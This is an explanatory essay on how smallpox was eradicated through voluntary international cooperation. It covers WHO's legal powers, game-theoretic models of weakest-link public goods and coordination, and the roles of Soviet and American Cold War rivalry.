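# How smallpox was eradicated without a world government, and whether the conditions could recur

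## Smallpox in 1967 and the powers WHO had

Smallpox was an infectious human disease, and the first disease that people deliberately eradicated. Eradication means permanently ending a disease's transmission everywhere, while elimination means ending it within one country or region. Through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, smallpox infected tens of millions of people and killed a fifth or more of them. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in October 1977. In May 1980 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, declared the disease eradicated.

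Eradication depended on every country, because travellers could carry smallpox back to the others from any place where it still circulated. Yet no authority could order a government to stop it. The countries that had to act included some of the poorest in the world, and several were fighting civil wars or recovering from them.

### The disease and the vaccine

Smallpox spread from person to person through close contact. The virus had no animal host, and nobody carried it for long after an infection. Survivors were immune, in practice for life. The distinctive rash made cases easy to find, and people who were infected without falling ill did not pass the virus on. Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson and colleagues describe these traits in *Lessons and Benefits*, the last chapter of WHO's 1988 history of the campaign, and call the combination unique among human infections. Several of them had run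 the programme, so the history is both a detailed record and the participants' own account.

In Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and some countries of eastern Africa, the prevailing form of smallpox was variola minor, a milder illness that killed few people. Health ministries there had many worse problems and gave smallpox low priority.

Edward Jenner, an English physician, showed in the 1790s that cowpox, a mild related infection, protected people against smallpox. For most of the time after that, the usual vaccine was a liquid that lost its strength in heat, so vaccination often failed in warm climates. Laboratories had a heat-stable vaccine from the 1920s but found it difficult to produce. By 1967 there was a freeze-dried version that kept well without refrigeration, was easy to give and protected people for years. WHO had estimated the cost of a vaccination at about ten US cents. A simple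 two-pronged needle, which came into use during the campaign, made vaccination even easier.

Vaccination had ended continuous smallpox transmission in the industrialized countries by the 1950s. These countries kept vaccinating and requiring vaccination certificates from travellers because the disease kept arriving from elsewhere. Europe had 13 imported outbreaks in the first few months of 1962.

### The position at the start of 1967

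In 1967, between 10 and 15 million people a year were catching smallpox. The disease was endemic in 31 countries or territories, meaning that it circulated there continuously. Twenty-three were in Africa, seven were in Asia, and one was Brazil. More than 1 billion people, about 31% of the world's population, lived in the 31. The seven in Asia, which included India, Pakistan and Indonesia, had 774 million people, so most of those at risk lived in a few countries.

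The case figure is an estimate because official reports included only a small share of cases. Governments reported 77,555 cases to WHO for 1959. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, an earlier chapter of the same history, WHO's smallpox staff first thought such reports covered at most about 5% of cases, and later estimated that the share was nearer 1%.

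### From the first proposal to the declaration

The idea of eradicating smallpox came before WHO's member states more than once before they put money behind it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1953–55 | WHO's first Director-General, Brock Chisholm, proposes global eradication; the member states study the idea for two years and reject it as unrealistic |
| 1958 | Viktor Zhdanov, deputy health minister of the Soviet Union, proposes it again |
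| May 1959 | The member states vote unanimously for global eradication |
| 1959–66 | The programme goes on with very little staff or money |
| May 1966 | The member states vote a special allocation of US$2.4 million a year |
| 1 January 1967 | The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme (the Intensified Programme) begins, with a goal of ten years |
| June 1970 | Health workers find the last cases in western and central Africa |
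| April 1971 | Brazil, and with it the Western Hemisphere, becomes free of smallpox |
| 1972 | Returning refugees reinfect Bangladesh after its war of independence |
| September 1973 | Greatly intensified campaigns begin in the last five endemic countries: Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia |
| 1975 | Transmission ends in Asia |
| August 1976 | Ethiopia contains its last outbreak, but the disease has re-entered Somalia |
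| 26 October 1977 | The last natural case occurs, in Somalia |
| May 1980 | The member states endorse the finding that smallpox is extinct in nature |

The unanimous vote of 1959 changed little at WHO headquarters. WHO's main priority was malaria, which it had committed in 1955 to eradicating. Between 1959 and 1966 it spent 10.8% of its regular budget on malaria and 0.2% on smallpox. For several years the full-time smallpox staff was one medical officer and a secretary, while 28 professionals at headquarters worked on malaria. Vaccine was also short. When WHO appealed for donations in June 1963, 15 countries pledged some 15 million doses. Eighteen months later it had accepted only about 6.6 million, from four countries, because other batches had failed quality tests or were still awaiting results. India alone needed 50 million doses for a year.

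The number of endemic countries nevertheless fell from 59 to 31 between 1959 and 1967. Some of this decline came from nine countries that were already close to stopping transmission in 1959. China, by far the largest of the nine with 657 million people, eliminated smallpox in about 1961 without belonging to WHO. WHO could not confirm this until a team visited in 1978.

The plan for the Intensified Programme kept mass vaccination but also required health workers to investigate every case they could find, trace its source and stop the infection spreading, which the earlier resolutions had not done. In the field this grew into surveillance and containment, which meant finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it instead of vaccinating everyone.

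After the last known case in a country, health workers had to keep searching for cases for at least two years. International commissions appointed by WHO then independently checked whether transmission had stopped, a process known as certification. Governments could safely stop vaccinating only after certification.

### What WHO could and could not do

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the main decisions to the World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting of the member states in which each state has one vote. The Assembly has three ways to set out what states should do, but none can bind a state against its will.

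- A recommendation binds nobody, though members must report each year on what they have done about it. The smallpox resolution of 1959 "recommends" that countries with the disease organise eradication programmes.
- A convention needs a two-thirds vote and then binds only the states that accept it. A state that declines has 18 months to explain why.
- Regulations, which cover matters such as quarantine and the naming of diseases, bind every member except those that reject them or enter a reservation in time.

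Regulations are the strongest of these instruments, but some governments sent no reports even though the International Sanitary Regulations required them to report their smallpox cases.

WHO's budget powers came closer to compulsion. The Assembly approves the budget and sets each member's share, so a state that votes against an increase still has to contribute to it. If a state does not pay, or in "other exceptional circumstances", the Assembly may suspend its vote and the services it receives. Using this power against a country that was slow to fight smallpox would have been counterproductive, because withdrawing WHO's help would have left the disease in place.

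WHO also could not send its own teams into a country without the government's consent, because its constitution provides for help to governments that request or accept it. Countries outside the organisation were even harder for WHO to reach, and several large ones, including China, were not members when the campaign began.

By 1963, four years after the unanimous resolution, the vote alone had achieved little. WHO counted 44 countries as endemic, of which 14 were running eradication programmes, 22 had programmes on paper and eight had done nothing. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, the cause was often inertia and sometimes a lack of resources. WHO "could not compel a Member State" to keep its pledge. It relied on persuasion and on whatever staff, vaccine and money its members gave it.

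### Weakest-link, best-shot and additive goods

A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. People are therefore tempted to free ride, leaving the work to others. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that how tempting this is depends largely on how the separate contributions combine. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) applies this idea to dealings between states.

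- With an additive good, the contributions simply add up. A collection for a village hall works like this: ten pounds buys the same amount of roof whoever gives it.
- With a best-shot good, the largest single contribution sets the level for everyone. If several laboratories look for a cure, the one that finds it serves all patients, and the efforts of the rest add little.
- With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Hirshleifer's example is a low island on which each household builds its own stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

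Theory predicts that people free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirm this.

Eradication itself was a weakest-link good. Smallpox returned to Peru from the Brazilian Amazon in 1963, after the country had been free of it since 1954, and cases from South Africa started an epidemic in Botswana in 1972. A better vaccine or needle was a best-shot good, useful everywhere once someone had developed it, and funding was an additive good.

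In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out a flaw in the island example. An islander who distrusts his neighbours can build a wall around his own land, which costs him more but keeps him dry whatever they do. National vaccination programmes protected the industrialized countries in a similar way. The protection was expensive and imperfect, but it allowed them to live with smallpox elsewhere, and for years they did. No country could end the disease by itself and so become free to stop vaccinating.

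### What "without world government" means

A world government would be a single authority able to make binding rules for all states and enforce them. No such authority made any country take part in eradicating smallpox. Each government that ran a campaign, admitted foreign staff or donated vaccine chose to do so, even if it was pressured or offered inducements.

The claim is compatible with a large role for an international organisation. Fenner, Henderson and colleagues regard WHO as essential, and doubt that national programmes with help from a few donor countries could have eradicated smallpox. The claim also does not rule out strong states putting pressure on weak ones. It concerns only relations between states. Governments could and did use legal compulsion within their own borders, as the Soviet Union had when it stopped transmission in 1936 through compulsory vaccination.

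Four explanations compete to account for how every country came to take part:

- Shared incentives were enough, because every state stood to gain from eradication and none could have it unless the others also did their part.
- Cold War rivalry made it possible, because the Soviet Union and the United States each had reasons of their own to sponsor the work.
- WHO's staff and technical assistance brought every country in, by persuading reluctant governments and supplying what the weaker ones lacked.
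- The endemic states did the work themselves, with their own health workers and largely at their own expense, and partly by compelling their own citizens.

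## The view that shared incentives were enough

Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, developed the first of these explanations in several papers between 2003 and 2013. He asked what governments would do if each considered only its own costs and benefits. In the most favourable case, self-interest could lead to eradication, provided each government expected the others to act and richer states helped those that could not manage alone.

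The argument depends on a difference between eradication and most other joint efforts by states. When several countries agree to cut pollution, a country that breaks the agreement still breathes the cleaner air and saves the expense. A country that lets smallpox circulate has no such advantage, because its own people keep catching the disease and every country has to keep vaccinating. Once the disease is gone, the benefit lasts without further spending on vaccination, so no government can save money later by quietly dropping out.

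### The vaccination threshold

Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), starts from a standard measure in epidemiology, the basic reproductive rate or R0. This is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If vaccination has made a fraction p of the population immune, only the remaining 1 − p can catch the disease, and each case leads on average to (1 − p) × R0 others. Transmission dies out when this number falls below one. Setting it equal to one and solving for p gives the critical level of vaccination:

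p = 1 − 1/R0

For a disease with an R0 of 5, the critical level is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. At that level, four of the five people a patient would have infected are immune, so each case only replaces itself. Any further vaccination makes outbreaks shrink. The unvaccinated 20% are safe too, because the virus can no longer reach them through a chain of other people. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity.

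Diseases that are more infectious have higher thresholds. Polio has an R0 of about 6, which puts its threshold at 83%, and measles can have an R0 more than twice as high, which puts its threshold above 90%. Smallpox had an especially low R0, though it varied from place to place. Crowding made smallpox harder to eliminate on the Indian subcontinent than in Africa.

The formula assumes that the vaccine always works and that people mix evenly. If a vaccine protected only 80% of those who received it, health workers would have to vaccinate everyone to make 80% immune. Surveillance and containment, however, could stop transmission without reaching the threshold across a whole country.

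Eradication depends on the lowest national level of vaccination rather than the global average. Suppose three countries of equal size face a disease with an R0 of 5. Two vaccinate everybody and the third vaccinates 40%. The average is 80%, which would be enough if the three populations mixed as one. In the third country, however, each case still leads to 0.6 × 5 = 3 others, so the disease survives there. Eradication therefore requires every country to reach the threshold, which is the epidemiological form of the weakest-link rule.

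### Why all countries might settle for control

Barrett uses "control" to mean a public policy that reduces a disease below the level that would result from people's own decisions, but does not end transmission. Without such a policy, vaccination would always stop short of the threshold needed to end transmission. Vaccination has drawbacks for each person, including a small risk of a severe reaction. Its benefit shrinks as other people are immunized, and at the threshold an unvaccinated person runs no risk from the disease. So at some point below the threshold, the next person is better off refusing. A government can correct this within its borders by subsidising or requiring vaccination.

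Between countries the same problem returns. If a neighbour vaccinates more, fewer infections cross the border and a government can relax its own programme. In Barrett's 2003 model, this leads identical countries to vaccinate too little even for the purpose of control. Let c be the cost of a vaccination, b the harm from an infection, and α the weight of domestic infection in a country's risk, with the rest coming from abroad. Each country then vaccinates a fraction

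p = 1 − c / ((1 + α) × b × R0)

The best level of control for all the countries together is 1 − c / (2 × b × R0), which is higher than the level each chooses alone because α is less than one. If R0 is 5, α is one half and a vaccination costs 2.5 times as much as an infection, each country vaccinates 67% of its population, although 75% would be better for them all. Both figures are below the 80% needed to end the disease.

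This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. There can also be a second equilibrium, in which every country eliminates the disease. If all the others have done so, a government can either pay for control every year indefinitely or pay once for a campaign that ends the need for it. It will eliminate the disease too if the savings are worth more than the campaign costs. Barrett showed that every country can prefer universal elimination to control and still continue with control, because a government that eliminates the disease alone must keep vaccinating against imported cases.

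This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to do its part if the others do theirs. The vaccination threshold for stopping transmission makes the choice unusually sharp. Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, found that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low rate of vaccination or eradication, and never a permanently high rate. A country that already vaccinates nearly enough to stop transmission is paying most of the cost of eradication without the saving from ending vaccination. The industrialized countries were in roughly that position in the 1960s, since they had eliminated smallpox but were still vaccinating.

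Barrett, in *Eradication versus control* (2004), sorted the possibilities into four cases.

| Costs and benefits | What states do on their own | What eradication would need |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication would cost the world more than it is worth | They control the disease | Nothing, because control is the better policy |
| Each state gains from elimination whatever the others do | They all eliminate it | Nothing further |
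| Each state gains from elimination, but only if all the others eliminate too | Either all control it or all eliminate it | Assurance that the others will act |
| The last state would lose by eliminating, although the world would gain | They control the disease | Enforcement, or payment to the last state |

Smallpox fits the third case less clearly than it may seem. In the 2003 model, control is a stable outcome only if a vaccination costs more than (1 + α) times the harm from an infection. A vaccination cost about ten US cents and the severe form of smallpox was often fatal, so smallpox was far from meeting this condition. Taken literally, the model puts most countries in the second case, where each would eliminate the disease without waiting for the others. The industrialized countries did that. The model also implies that identical countries would all make the same choice, but by 1967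 some had eliminated smallpox and 31 had not.

The countries differed, and Barrett (2004) attributes the difference mainly to administration. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, though from avoided infections rather than avoided vaccination, and the additional cost of elimination to India was only about US$17 million. India and many other poor countries had tried to eliminate smallpox on their own but failed because they lacked the technical and managerial expertise. On this account, the weakest countries lacked the means more than the will, so they needed help from other states, which demands more of those states than reassurance does.

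### Why the last country may refuse

Some countries also lacked the incentive. Barrett's 2003 paper proves that coordination will not always be enough, even when eradication would benefit the world as a whole. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one no longer receives infections from its neighbours, so its people are at less risk and it gains less from elimination. Its decision also determines whether the whole world can stop vaccinating, but a self-interested government counts only its own share of that gain.

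The last country therefore applies a stricter test than the world would. It weighs only its own future savings against the cost of its campaign. A global planner would compare the costs with the savings of all countries, including the earlier savings from fewer infections crossing borders. In some cases, then, the world ought to eradicate the disease even though the last government is right, from its own point of view, to refuse.

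Whether elimination is worthwhile also depends on how a government values the future, because it pays for the campaign once and saves money later. Suppose that control costs a country 1 unit a year and elimination would cost 20 units at once. At a discount rate of 3%, saving 1 unit a year forever is worth about 33 units today, so elimination is worth the cost. At 10%, which might suit a government with urgent needs and little money, the same saving is worth only 10 units, half the cost of elimination.

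Ethiopia came close to this in practice. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of the final stages of disease elimination, notes that famine was a much bigger problem there than the mild form of smallpox. In the model's terms, b was small, and money and health workers had better uses. A vaccination also cost far more than ten cents once it included reaching scattered villages with few roads and few staff.

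The same review describes a similar change among individuals. As a disease becomes rare, the vaccine can come to seem riskier than the disease, and some people stop accepting it. Those who refuse then make up a growing share of the people who can still be infected. This makes the last stage of elimination harder, just as the last country makes eradication harder, because other people's success removes the reason to take part.

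### An example with three countries

A hypothetical example shows what can be done about a country that would lose by taking part. Countries A, B and C all have the disease, and they gain only if all three eliminate it.

| Country | Gain if all three eliminate | Cost of eliminating | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | +16 |
| B | 20 | 4 | +16 |
| C | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| All three | 46 | 17 | +29 |

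A and B would each eliminate the disease if they were sure the other two would. C would not, because even if A and B had both finished, it would spend 9 to gain 6. A and B know this, so they do nothing either, and all three end up with zero although 29 was available. Promises and meetings cannot solve this, because C is not held back by doubt about the others. An authority able to order C to act could solve it, but so could a transfer to C of at least 3. At 3, C breaks even, and above 3 it gains by acting.

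Either A or B could pay the 3 alone and end up with 16 − 3 = 13 instead of nothing, but each would rather the other paid. Suppose they split the cost if both offer.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gets 14.5, B gets 14.5 | A gets 13, B gets 16 |
| **A does not pay** | A gets 16, B gets 13 | Both get 0 |

If B refuses, A gains by paying, because 13 is better than 0, so the outcome in which nobody pays is not an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by refusing whatever the other does, and so both refuse. Here, two willing donors only have to settle which of them will pay 3 to produce a gain of 29. Economists sometimes call this a game of chicken, since each side may hold out in the hope that the other gives way.

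If donor A refuses to pay, it receives 16 if B pays and nothing if B also refuses. If A pays, it receives 14.5 if B also pays and 13 if B refuses. A therefore does better by refusing only if it thinks B is at least 90% likely to pay. On these numbers, the last country should usually get its money.

The problem would be harder if C's cost were 26 instead of 9, because C would then need 20 to take part. A and B each have only 16 to gain, so neither could profitably pay that alone, but together they could. Neither paying would be an equilibrium, but so would various ways of sharing the bill, so each would need assurance that the other would contribute. Doubt about whether the campaign will work also makes the problem harder. If A has to spend its own 4 and the 3 for C before it knows the outcome, it needs a better than 35% chance of success to justify spending 7 for a gain of 20. The failure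 of malaria eradication gave governments in the 1960s good reason to think the chance was low.

The third complication is that if C receives 3 in cash in advance, it can keep the money and skip the campaign. A donor would be wiser to pay as the work goes on, or to give vaccine, vehicles and staff that are of little use for anything else. Help in kind also suits a country like India, which wanted to eliminate smallpox but lacked the organisation to do it.

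### Weakest-link games in the laboratory

The donors' problem involves a few rich states, but elimination depended on dozens of states. Even when they all preferred the same outcome, each had to believe that all the others would succeed. If 31 endemic countries each had an independent 98% chance of success, the chance of all succeeding would be about 53%. At 95% each, it would be about 20%.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested whether people can overcome this kind of doubt. They put 14 to 16 people in each group and asked each person to choose a whole number from 1 to 7 without consulting the others. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Some of the possible earnings show the dilemma.

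| Own choice | Lowest choice in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | not possible | not possible | $0.70 |

Everybody does best when everybody chooses 7, and nobody can then gain by free riding with a lower number. Any other number is also an equilibrium if the whole group settles on it, because a person who goes higher alone only loses money. A person who chooses 7 risks ending up with 10 cents instead of the 70 cents guaranteed by choosing 1.

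The groups played ten rounds, and after each round the players learned only the result. *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments (Devetag and Ortmann 2006), reports that choices fell quickly to 1, the worst of the seven equilibria, and stayed there. Van Huyck and his colleagues also tried removing the penalty for choosing above the minimum, and groups soon reached 7, the best outcome. When the penalty came back, their choices collapsed again. Other researchers found the same collapse in groups of 6 to 14 people.

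Pairs who played together repeatedly did much better and reached the best outcome, but people whose partner changed at random did not reach it. The payoffs may help explain why group size matters so much. If the only choices are 7 and 1, a player should pick 7 when there is at least an even chance that everybody else will. That requires a 50% chance that a single partner will pick 7, but a 95% chance for each of 14 others who decide independently.

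These experiments fit the years from 1959 to 1966 rather well, when a unanimous vote was followed by very little action. But they leave out most of what governments could do to reassure each other. Devetag and Ortmann collect later experiments that put some of it back:

- In a two-player game with a safe option and a better but riskier one, messages from one player to the other helped only partly. When both could send messages, coordination failures disappeared.
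- Free messages of the form "I intend to play 7" led groups to the best outcome quickly, with the same payoff table that had produced the collapse.
- Small groups that had learned to cooperate could take in new members one at a time and go on cooperating, if the newcomers knew the group's history.
- Groups also did better when players could observe what others had done, when the best outcome paid more, and when effort cost less.

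Devetag and Ortmann judge from this evidence that groups will usually manage to coordinate, in real life as well as in experiments. They admit that researchers have done little to match the payoffs in these games to those in real situations. No experiment with students and small sums can show how far a health minister trusts 30 other governments.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes weakest-link goods when the parties act in sequence and can see what earlier ones have done. Only the best equilibrium then survives, because a party that goes first knows that the next will match it. Smallpox elimination was sequential in this sense, and the later countries could see from western Africa and Brazil that it was possible. But the result still depends on the least interested party having enough to gain, so acting in sequence does not help a country in C's position.

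Heijmans and Moura (2023), in *Pandemic Policy in a Global Game*, modelled regions that can control an outbreak only if enough of them make the effort. They found that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about the costs and benefits leaves only one equilibrium, and in some cases that equilibrium is an avoidable pandemic. In their model, more harmful diseases are less likely to cause one. By this logic, shared incentives were more likely to be enough against smallpox in India than against the mild form in Ethiopia.

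The endemic countries of 1967 were better placed than the players in the experiment. WHO staff could talk to all of them, the World Health Assembly met every year, and certification let each government check on the others before it stopped vaccinating. Delay by one country also did less damage than a low choice by one player, which permanently reduced earnings for that round. A country that eliminated smallpox in 1975 contributed as much to eradication as one that did so in 1970, although the others had to pay for a few more years of vaccination.

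### Barrett's change of emphasis

Barrett's 2003 paper ends pessimistically. He writes in the abstract that in general "eradication will require strong international institutions", though he softens this to "sometimes" in the conclusion. He reasons from the last-country problem. If one government does better by refusing, somebody has to make it act, and WHO had no power to do so.

A year later Barrett was more hopeful, because he had taken into account the differences between rich and poor countries, which the earlier model left out. Rich countries would save so much on vaccination that they could gain by paying for elimination elsewhere. They would not even have to pay the full cost, because poor countries had their own reasons to control the disease and needed help only with the rest. Barrett calculated that the United States would have gained far more than it spent even if it had paid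 the entire international cost of the campaign. He concluded that eradication must have been a Nash equilibrium, one that "the anarchic international system" could support.

The two conclusions are compatible. The last country may refuse, as the 2003 paper says, but a transfer can persuade it without enforcement. Whether a transfer is enough depends on how large it must be relative to what a single donor would gain. For smallpox, the transfer needed was small by comparison. Donors would have less reason to pay to eliminate a disease that rich countries do not have to vaccinate against, or one that costs much more to eliminate.

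The 2004 argument shows that paying was in the interest of at least one state, but contributions stayed low throughout the campaign. Barrett examines this discrepancy in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007). Theory suggests that neither elimination nor assistance to weaker countries should have been vulnerable to free riding, yet eradication "very nearly failed". He had already offered two explanations in 2004. A state that would gain even if it paid for everything may still hold back because it expects others to contribute and thinks it fair that they should. The country's gains are also spread thinly among its citizens, so although nobody opposes eradication, nobody lobbies hard for it.

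The first explanation is the game of chicken between A and B. The second is more damaging to the theory, because it means a government may not act on its country's interest at all. The United States eventually saved US$150 million a year, but such a saving matters to a treasury only if someone there adds up the small sums that hospitals, travellers and local health departments spend on vaccination.

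By 2013, in *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame*, Barrett was describing two separate games. In the elimination game, some countries will eliminate a disease only if they are sure that all the others will. In the financing game, "each country would rather free ride than contribute". Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi reviewed 43 economic studies in *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (2015) and concluded that countries will have opportunities to free ride, so some form of incentive or penalty will be necessary. For smallpox, that conclusion applies more to funding than to elimination, since a country that let the disease circulate was harming its own people first.

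Shared incentives explain why no government tried to keep smallpox, why a modest amount of help could bring in the weakest countries, and why eradication lasted without an enforcer. They are much less useful for explaining when eradication happened. In 1959 the United States was already paying for vaccination and people in India were already dying of smallpox, so both countries stood to gain from eradication eight years before the Intensified Programme began. A model with two stable outcomes is consistent with both the neglect of the early 1960s and the success of the 1970s, but it does not explain what moved the world from one to the other. Somebody had to propose eradication, offer vaccine before others had promised anything, and keep asking for money, and in Barrett's model no government has a particular reason to go first.

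## The view that Cold War rivalry made it possible

The Soviet Union backed a global campaign against smallpox in 1958, and the United States joined it in 1965. Both governments wanted the goodwill of poor and newly independent countries, and sponsoring a health campaign was one way to win it. The Cold War explanation therefore includes an incentive that Barrett's model lacks. Every country would benefit from the end of smallpox, whoever paid for it, but only the sponsors would gain prestige from the campaign.

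The Harvard historian Erez Manela made this case in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), using the archives of WHO and the US government. He describes a paradox in which competition made the United States and the Soviet Union more interested in poor countries, and that interest led to arguably their most successful collaboration of the Cold War. Bob Reinhardt's *The End of a Global Pox* (2015) concentrates on the American side and treats the campaign as an exercise of American technological, medical and political power.

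### The Soviet proposal

The Soviet Union and its allies stopped taking part in WHO in 1948, protesting that it sent too little help to Eastern Europe. They came back after Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister, attended the World Health Assembly of May 1958 with the first delegation the Soviet Union had ever sent there. Because the Assembly met that year in Minneapolis, Zhdanov began with the American president Thomas Jefferson, who had written to Jenner in 1806 that future nations would know of smallpox only from history.

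Zhdanov's practical argument concerned imported cases. Travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing smallpox into the Soviet Union, mainly into its Central Asian republics. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, the country recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, or about 67 a year. Manela gives a much higher figure of "hundreds" a year, but even the lower number was enough to keep the government vaccinating. Zhdanov reasoned that a coordinated campaign would cost the smallpox-free countries less than protecting themselves indefinitely. Barrett made much the same calculation for the United States almost half a century later.

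The Soviet government also had political reasons. It had long presented the end of smallpox at home as proof of what its system could do. WHO's largest programme, malaria eradication, depended heavily on American money and had no role for Soviet experts, who saw it as a bid for American influence in poor countries. Manela thinks they were largely right. Smallpox gave the Soviet Union a campaign of its own to lead, with a vaccine that its laboratories could make in bulk. Along with its proposal, the Soviet government gave WHO 25 million doses and separately offered help to eight countries: Burma, Cambodia, Ghana, Guinea, India, Indonesia, Iraq and Pakistan. All but Iraq had become independent since 1945.

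Zhdanov seems to have cared more about the disease than the diplomacy. The WHO history traces the initiative to him personally. After taking charge of communicable disease control in 1951, he studied which infections his country could eliminate next, encouraged by its success with smallpox and by a campaign that had ended guinea worm disease in Central Asia in 1932. Khrushchev's change of policy explains how Zhdanov came to be in Minneapolis proposing eradication, but not why he wanted it.

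The Soviet Union's return to the World Health Organization also helped Viktor Zhdanov win the vote for his eradication proposal. Member states had rejected a similar proposal from Chisholm three years earlier. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who later directed the Intensified Programme, discussed the change in an interview, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013). He recalled that other countries were pleased to have the Soviet Union back and anxious to show solidarity. Supporting the proposal for that reason did not commit them to funding it, which may be one reason why so little money followed.

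### American silence and Soviet complaints

The United States was WHO's largest donor, but its delegates showed little enthusiasm in 1958 and said nothing in the 1959 debate. Manela found a briefing paper that American officials wrote for Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. In it they recommended pointing to the malaria programme as evidence of American support for WHO and welcoming Soviet help with it, which meant that the Soviets could cooperate on health by joining the American project.

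Soviet delegates complained about WHO's handling of smallpox at one World Health Assembly after another. In 1961 one observed that only one regional chapter of WHO's annual report dealt seriously with the disease. In 1962 another regretted that WHO had not used all the specialists her government had offered. By 1965 M. A. Akhmeteli was calling malaria eradication WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox its "foster child". The Soviet Union meanwhile gave most of the vaccine that WHO received, and sent a much larger amount directly to India.

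One great power's sponsorship was therefore not enough to get WHO to act. The Cold War explanation has to depend on both powers' support, or on whatever led the United States to join.

But American opposition had softened before Johnson spoke. At the 1963 Assembly an American delegate, C. L. Williams, criticised the tiny sum proposed for smallpox and said WHO should fund the work from its regular budget instead of waiting for donations. A year later the United States and the Soviet Union, with Australia, Chile, India and Liberia, sponsored a resolution demanding a proper plan. India's mass vaccination campaign was already using Soviet vaccine and local currency supplied by the United States. These episodes, all from the WHO history, make the change of 1965 look less abrupt than in Manela's account, which treats a presidential statement that April as the first tangible sign of American support.

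### Johnson's decision

American health experts had been losing faith in malaria eradication. In 1962 James Watt, who directed international health at the US Public Health Service, asked members of the American Public Health Association which disease the country should help to eradicate. Several proposed smallpox. One judged that eradicating smallpox was "almost certainly" possible and eradicating malaria only "perhaps" so. Another argument was that eradicating even one disease would prove it could be done deliberately. Field trials also showed that a new American device, the jet injector, could cut the cost of mass vaccination by two-thirds.

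Manela argues that the professional consensus needed an occasion to win President Johnson's commitment, and two came in 1965. The first was World Health Day on 7 April, for which WHO had chosen smallpox as the theme. A health official suggested that Johnson issue a statement. According to the WHO history nothing came of this, but Manela, using Johnson's papers, reports that the White House released the proposed text with minor changes. The second was International Cooperation Year, which the United Nations had declared for 1965 to mark its twentieth anniversary. Johnson had set up a cabinet-level committee under Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, to plan the American contribution.

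The war in Vietnam was harming the United States' reputation in poorer countries, and Johnson's advisers were looking for ways to show a commitment to cooperation. Smallpox eradication was cheap and nobody objected to it. On 18 May, while the Assembly was in session, Johnson announced that the United States was ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975", but he did not promise a specific sum.

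The Johnson administration justified its health programmes differently to different audiences. Johnson told the world that International Cooperation Year was a chance to turn to a struggle "not of man against man, but of man against nature". At home, one official set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and said that the best breeding place for communism was disease and poverty. Manela concludes that internationalists could support smallpox eradication as a way of rising above the Cold War, while hard-line anti-communists could support it as a way of winning it. But the official's speech was about health aid in general, and Manela does not show that it won over anyone who would otherwise have opposed the smallpox programme.

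Reinhardt puts more weight on what American liberals believed. Johnson's domestic programme, the Great Society, aimed to use government money and expertise against poverty and disease. In *The Fascinating Puzzlement over Smallpox Eradication*, a short essay on his book, Reinhardt credits "the internationalist approach of Great Society liberalism" with making eradication possible, and presents the campaign as serving both global health and foreign policy. That liberalism helps to explain why Johnson's staff liked the idea, but not the original proposal, which a Soviet official had made while Johnson was still a senator.

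The practical part of the American commitment began as an attempt to avoid a measles programme. The US Agency for International Development (AID) had agreed to support measles vaccination in 11 countries of western and central Africa, and asked the federal Communicable Disease Center (CDC) to help. Henderson, who ran the CDC's surveillance section, thought the plan was bad public health. Measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose, and governments that could not afford ten cents for yellow fever vaccine would have to stop vaccinating when the aid ended. Smallpox vaccine cost one or two cents. He and his colleagues proposed combining measles control with smallpox eradication across 18 countries, at five times the cost AID had expected.

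Henderson did not expect the proposal to be accepted. Frank Smith's *A Healthy Dose of Realism* (2020) quotes him as saying that "we proposed what was patently unacceptable", and describes the proposal as a bureaucratic manoeuvre meant to kill the measles plan. But Johnson had made a public pledge and had no programme yet to fulfil it, so his staff accepted the proposal in full and announced it in November 1965. Cold War politics had created a demand for a large, visible health programme, and the proposal met it.

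### How the two sides worked together

WHO's senior officials doubted that eradication would work and wanted the United States to take responsibility for it. They insisted that the Americans send Henderson to run the programme. The Soviet government objected that the idea had been Soviet and that a Russian should be in charge. Henderson arrived in Geneva in the autumn of 1966, with the US government still paying his salary. He needed Soviet help immediately, because only the Soviet Union had the facilities to produce vaccine on the scale the programme required.

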